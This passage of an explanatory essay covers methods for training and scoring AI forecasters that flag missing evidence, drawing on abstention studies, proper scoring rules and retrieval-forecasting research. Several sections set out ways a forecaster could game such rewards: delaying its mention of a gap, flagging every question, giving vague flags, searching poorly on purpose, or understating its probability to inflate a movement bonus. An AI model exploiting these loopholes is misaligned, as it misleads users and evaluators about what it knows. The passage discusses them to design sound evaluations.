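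Imagine that the regulator could announce its decision twice, with a separate 5% chance each time that the announcement departs from the letter. A forecaster that has not read the letter gives 50% to approval in the first announcement. If the first announcement is an approval, the forecaster should raise its probability for the second to 90.5%. After one toss of a fair coin lands heads, the forecast for the next toss stays at 50%. Johnson and colleagues measure the difference as

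V = P(yes) × [P(yes again | yes) − P(yes)]

For the letter, V is 0.5 × (0.905 − 0.5) = 0.2025. Reading the letter would improve the expected Brier score by the same amount. For the coin, V is zero. If a model is calibrated when it predicts pairs, V equals the average squared difference between its probability and the true probability.

An ordinary proper scoring rule can now reward honesty. Under log loss on the pair, a forecaster that predicts the drug announcements will usually agree expects a penalty of 1.45 bits, compared with 2 bits if it treats them as unrelated. For two coin tosses, predicting agreement raises the expected penalty from 2 bits to 2.77. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also uses pairs this way, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the method to more than two answers.

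Johnson and colleagues tested the method on images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict how the labels for each image would be divided. On a harder version of this task, an ensemble of eight ordinary models gave an average variance of 0.014, but its true squared error was 0.148. The better of two models trained on pairs gave 0.153, against a true error of 0.150.

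Another of their experiments is more like the sealed-letter case. Experts crossed a simulated frozen lake, always knowing which patch was unsafe, and a model learned from pairs of expert routes that avoided the same patch. The model could see the patch only half the time. When it couldn't, its decoding rule rejected routes across the lake and kept those that went around the lake.

This method needs two answers that depend on the same hidden fact but are otherwise independent, and one-off events rarely provide them. The regulator announces its decision on a drug only once. Pairing that decision with the one on a second drug with a similar public file would give a V of zero, as if nothing were hidden, because the second drug has its own letter. Two newspaper reports of the same decision would nearly always agree, but so would two reports of the same coin toss. V would be at its maximum of 0.25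 in both cases, even though the coin toss involves no hidden fact.

Some forecasts come closer, such as those for two hospitals' separate trials of the same drug, where both results depend on whether the drug works. Even there, a high V shows only that learning some fixed fact would help, not that anyone knows it. For example, a coin with an unknown bias would have a high V even if no one had ever tested it.

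### Training models to act on gaps

Other researchers have trained models to respond to missing information in questions that would have a definite answer if complete. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (May 2026), Gu, Li and colleagues measured separately how often a model noticed missing information while reasoning and how often it abstained in its final answer. Their method makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, loses 1 for declining to answer a complete question, and earns another point if its answer is consistent with its initial judgment.

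| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, instructions only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, instructions only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

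After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. Qwen3 detected no more gaps than it did with instructions alone, so training mainly improved how it responded to the gaps it detected. Training also lowered accuracy on complete questions by four to five points. A forecaster could use the same initial judgment to decide whether to flag missing evidence, but it should then still give a probability, whereas Gu and colleagues' models stop.

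Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, published in September, also rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed a gap. In their experiment with people, the 83 participants they analysed took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on. The reward is

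0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A correct abstention that mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 earns 0.625. Stopping at sentence 6 instead would earn 0.917.

Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of about 15 or 18 points across four small models (the paper gives both figures). Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. Rewarding correctness alone also raised abstention, so the main benefit of the extra term was shorter reasoning.

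Tsvilodub and colleagues point out a loophole in the formula. A model could keep all 20 sentences, wait until sentence 19 to mention the gap, and still score 0.975. Their models mostly shortened their reasoning instead, but a reward for flagging missing evidence could have similar loopholes.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker when its reasoning on factual questions seemed unreliable. Their system used the marker and a probe of the model's internal state to send 88% of wrong answers for a further search, up from 15%. In training, a correct answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. The rule is another confidence threshold,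 so a forecaster trained on it would mark both the coin and the letter.

### Training on real forecasts

In a study from August, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 past news questions under five proper scoring rules. On 965 new questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.186, and the trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Calibration error was 0.110 for the original, 0.057 for the version trained on the Brier score, and 0.043 for the version trained on the log score.

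The rules also seemed to produce different kinds of error. The researchers estimated that training on the Brier score added more information about outcomes than training on the log score, but left more random variation. They trained only once with each of the five rules, though this difference held when they repeated the Brier and log training.

Average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 663 for the original model. So the reasoning can change a lot even when all the rewards are proper, and a sentence about missing evidence could disappear without affecting the reward.

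Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, published in October, trained a model to search a dated news archive as well as to forecast. They divide the model's shortfall into two gaps. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the expected shortfall is the average of

(q − r)² + (r − p)²

where p is the model's probability, r is the best forecast from the articles it found, and q is the best forecast from the whole archive. The information gap, (q − r)², comes from poor searching, and the reporting gap, (r − p)², comes from poor use of what the model found.

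Training lowered the Brier score on one benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better, and this version of the score adds up the errors on every possible answer). To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to several models. The models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles the trained system had found than with articles the original had found. When both systems had the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so part of the gain came from better default probabilities.

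Neither gap measures the effect of not having read the sealed letter. If the archive contains everything public about the drug, then p, r and q can all be 50%, which makes both gaps zero. Another term could measure the squared distance between q and the forecast of someone who had read the letter, which would be 0.45², or 0.2025. Better searching and reporting can't reduce that term, but the forecaster could use a flag to tell the user about it.

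Ye and colleagues also tested a version that kept a notebook, which included unresolved questions, from one forecast date to the next. It scored 0.630, slightly worse than the 0.626 without a notebook. They suggest that training didn't directly reward the notebook for improving later forecasts. Notes about missing evidence will probably also need their own reward.

### A flag with four fields

The evidence suggests that a forecaster's flag should state what information is missing, who probably has it, when it may become available and how much it could change the forecast. This design is a proposal, and no one appears to have tested it as a whole. The table gives an example flag for a version of Question B in which the forecaster is 80% sure that the committee has voted.

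| Field | Entry for the drug | How to check it later |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | The committee's vote (80% likely to have happened) | Find the date of the vote in the minutes |
| Who probably has it | Committee members and senior officials | See who received the result |
| When it may become available | At tomorrow's announcement | Compare with the publication date |
| How far it could move the forecast | From 50% to about 95% or 5% | Ask an independent forecaster to forecast with the vote included |

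Each field helps with a different decision. A user who knows what is missing can look for it, and one who knows who has it can ask that person for it or refuse to bet against them. The date shows whether the user can wait for it. The expected movement helps the user decide whether the evidence is worth getting.

The possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, also have to average out to the forecast the user sees. Here there is a 40% chance of a vote to approve, a 40% chance of a vote to refuse and a 20% chance of no vote yet, so the average is 0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%. Software could reject any flag that fails this check.

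### Scoring flags by later forecasts

The impossibility argument applies to scores that use only the outcome. A developer can also use a later forecast from someone who has seen the missing evidence. That forecast is an imperfect estimate of the probability, which a single outcome does not reveal.

Suppose the forecaster predicts m, the squared movement of an independent reference forecast, and the actual squared movement is d². With a penalty of (m − d²)², the forecaster does best on average by reporting the squared movement it expects. It should expect 0.8 × 0.2025 = 0.162 for the drug and zero for the coin until the toss, so the two questions now have different best answers.

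The measurement has to end before the outcome is public. Otherwise, the forecast for the coin would jump from 50% to 0% or 100%, a squared movement of 0.25, which is more than the letter produces. But if the letter stays sealed until the announcement, a market price may not move before the measurement ends. Price movements therefore suit evidence that usually comes out early, such as a leaked vote or a trial result. As with CruxBench's price-based scores, unrelated news can move the price, so a developer would need to compare flagged questions with unflagged ones that have similar prices and deadlines.

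The reference forecast should not be the forecaster's own. Suppose the right forecast is 80% and the letter would move it to 95% or 5%. The expected squared movement is 0.1125 from an honest forecast of 80%, but 0.2025 from a false forecast of 50%. Reporting 50% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.09 and increases the expected movement by the same amount. A bonus that gave movement more weight than accuracy would therefore reward the forecaster for understating what it knew.

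### Planted gaps and matched cases

When a developer plants a gap, they know what is missing. Recall is the share of gaps the forecaster flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A flag should count as correct only if it names the missing evidence, because a forecaster could flag the right case for the wrong reason.

The developer could test the forecaster on past decisions with open records, provided the model did not learn the outcomes in training. The first test would use the public file from the day after a committee's vote, and the second would add the vote to that file. The forecaster should flag the vote as missing in the first test and use it in the second. A file from the week before the vote would test the date field, since the evidence did not yet exist. Matched cases that depend on chance, such as the lottery draw held live on Friday, would show whether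 the forecaster flags missing evidence whenever an outcome is uncertain. The developer should also vary the prompt's format, because Aggarwal's fine-tuned model lost much of its skill when the format changed.

Precision depends heavily on how common gaps are. The selective forecaster in the earlier example, with ten letters among 100 questions, raised eight correct flags and nine false ones, for a precision of 47%. If 50 of the 100 questions had gaps, the same rates would produce 40 correct flags and five false ones, raising precision to 89%. A developer should report recall and the false-flag rate, then calculate precision for the mix of questions that users actually ask.

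### Constant and vague flags

The easiest way to game a test is to flag every question. That lost money in the earlier example, where gaps were rare. But in the test where half the cases have gaps, flagging everything earns 1,250 at the same costs, nearly as much as the selective forecaster's 1,350, so training on that mix would do little to make the model selective. A developer could make gaps as rare in training as they are in use, or score the model on recall minus the false-flag rate, as suggested for the visa lotteries.

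Vague flags are harder to catch. "New information may emerge" is true of almost any question, and a generous grader could match it to whatever came out later. Developers can require the forecaster to turn the first field into a yes-or-no question with its own probability, such as "Had the committee voted by March 1? 80%." A vague warning can't be put in this form, and developers can grade the answer with the Brier score. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should judge whether the wording is specific enough.

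A forecaster could also earn credit by searching badly and then reporting public documents as missing. To prevent this, the developer could run a standard search and count a flag as false if the evidence was in the search results or the forecaster's inputs. A forecaster should also earn no credit for naming the outcome as the missing evidence, as in "the result of the toss is not yet known", since it could make the same kind of statement about any forecast.

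### Evidence that never becomes public

Some flags will be impossible to check. If a forecaster flags a secret merger negotiation and no merger follows, outsiders may never learn whether the talks took place. Counting the flag as false would train the forecaster not to flag the most private evidence, which is often what a user most needs to know about. Leaving it out of the score would let the forecaster avoid penalties for bad flags by making claims that nobody can check.

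A developer can at least report the range of possible precision. If records confirm 40 of 100 flags, refute 20 and leave 40 unresolved, precision is between 40% and 80%. Dropping the unresolved flags would give 67%, but this could be misleading because the gaps are probably not random. For example, a leak can confirm a flag about a real negotiation, but a flag about one that never happened is hard to refute. A high share of unresolved flags should also count as a warning that the forecaster may be choosing claims that are hard to check.

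Organisations could test forecasters on decisions that the organisations have made but not announced. A university that has secretly chosen a new president could ask a forecaster about the appointment, then ask the same about a search that is still open. The university would know which question already had an answer and who knew it, so it could privately grade the forecaster's reports of missing evidence without waiting for anyone to publish that evidence.
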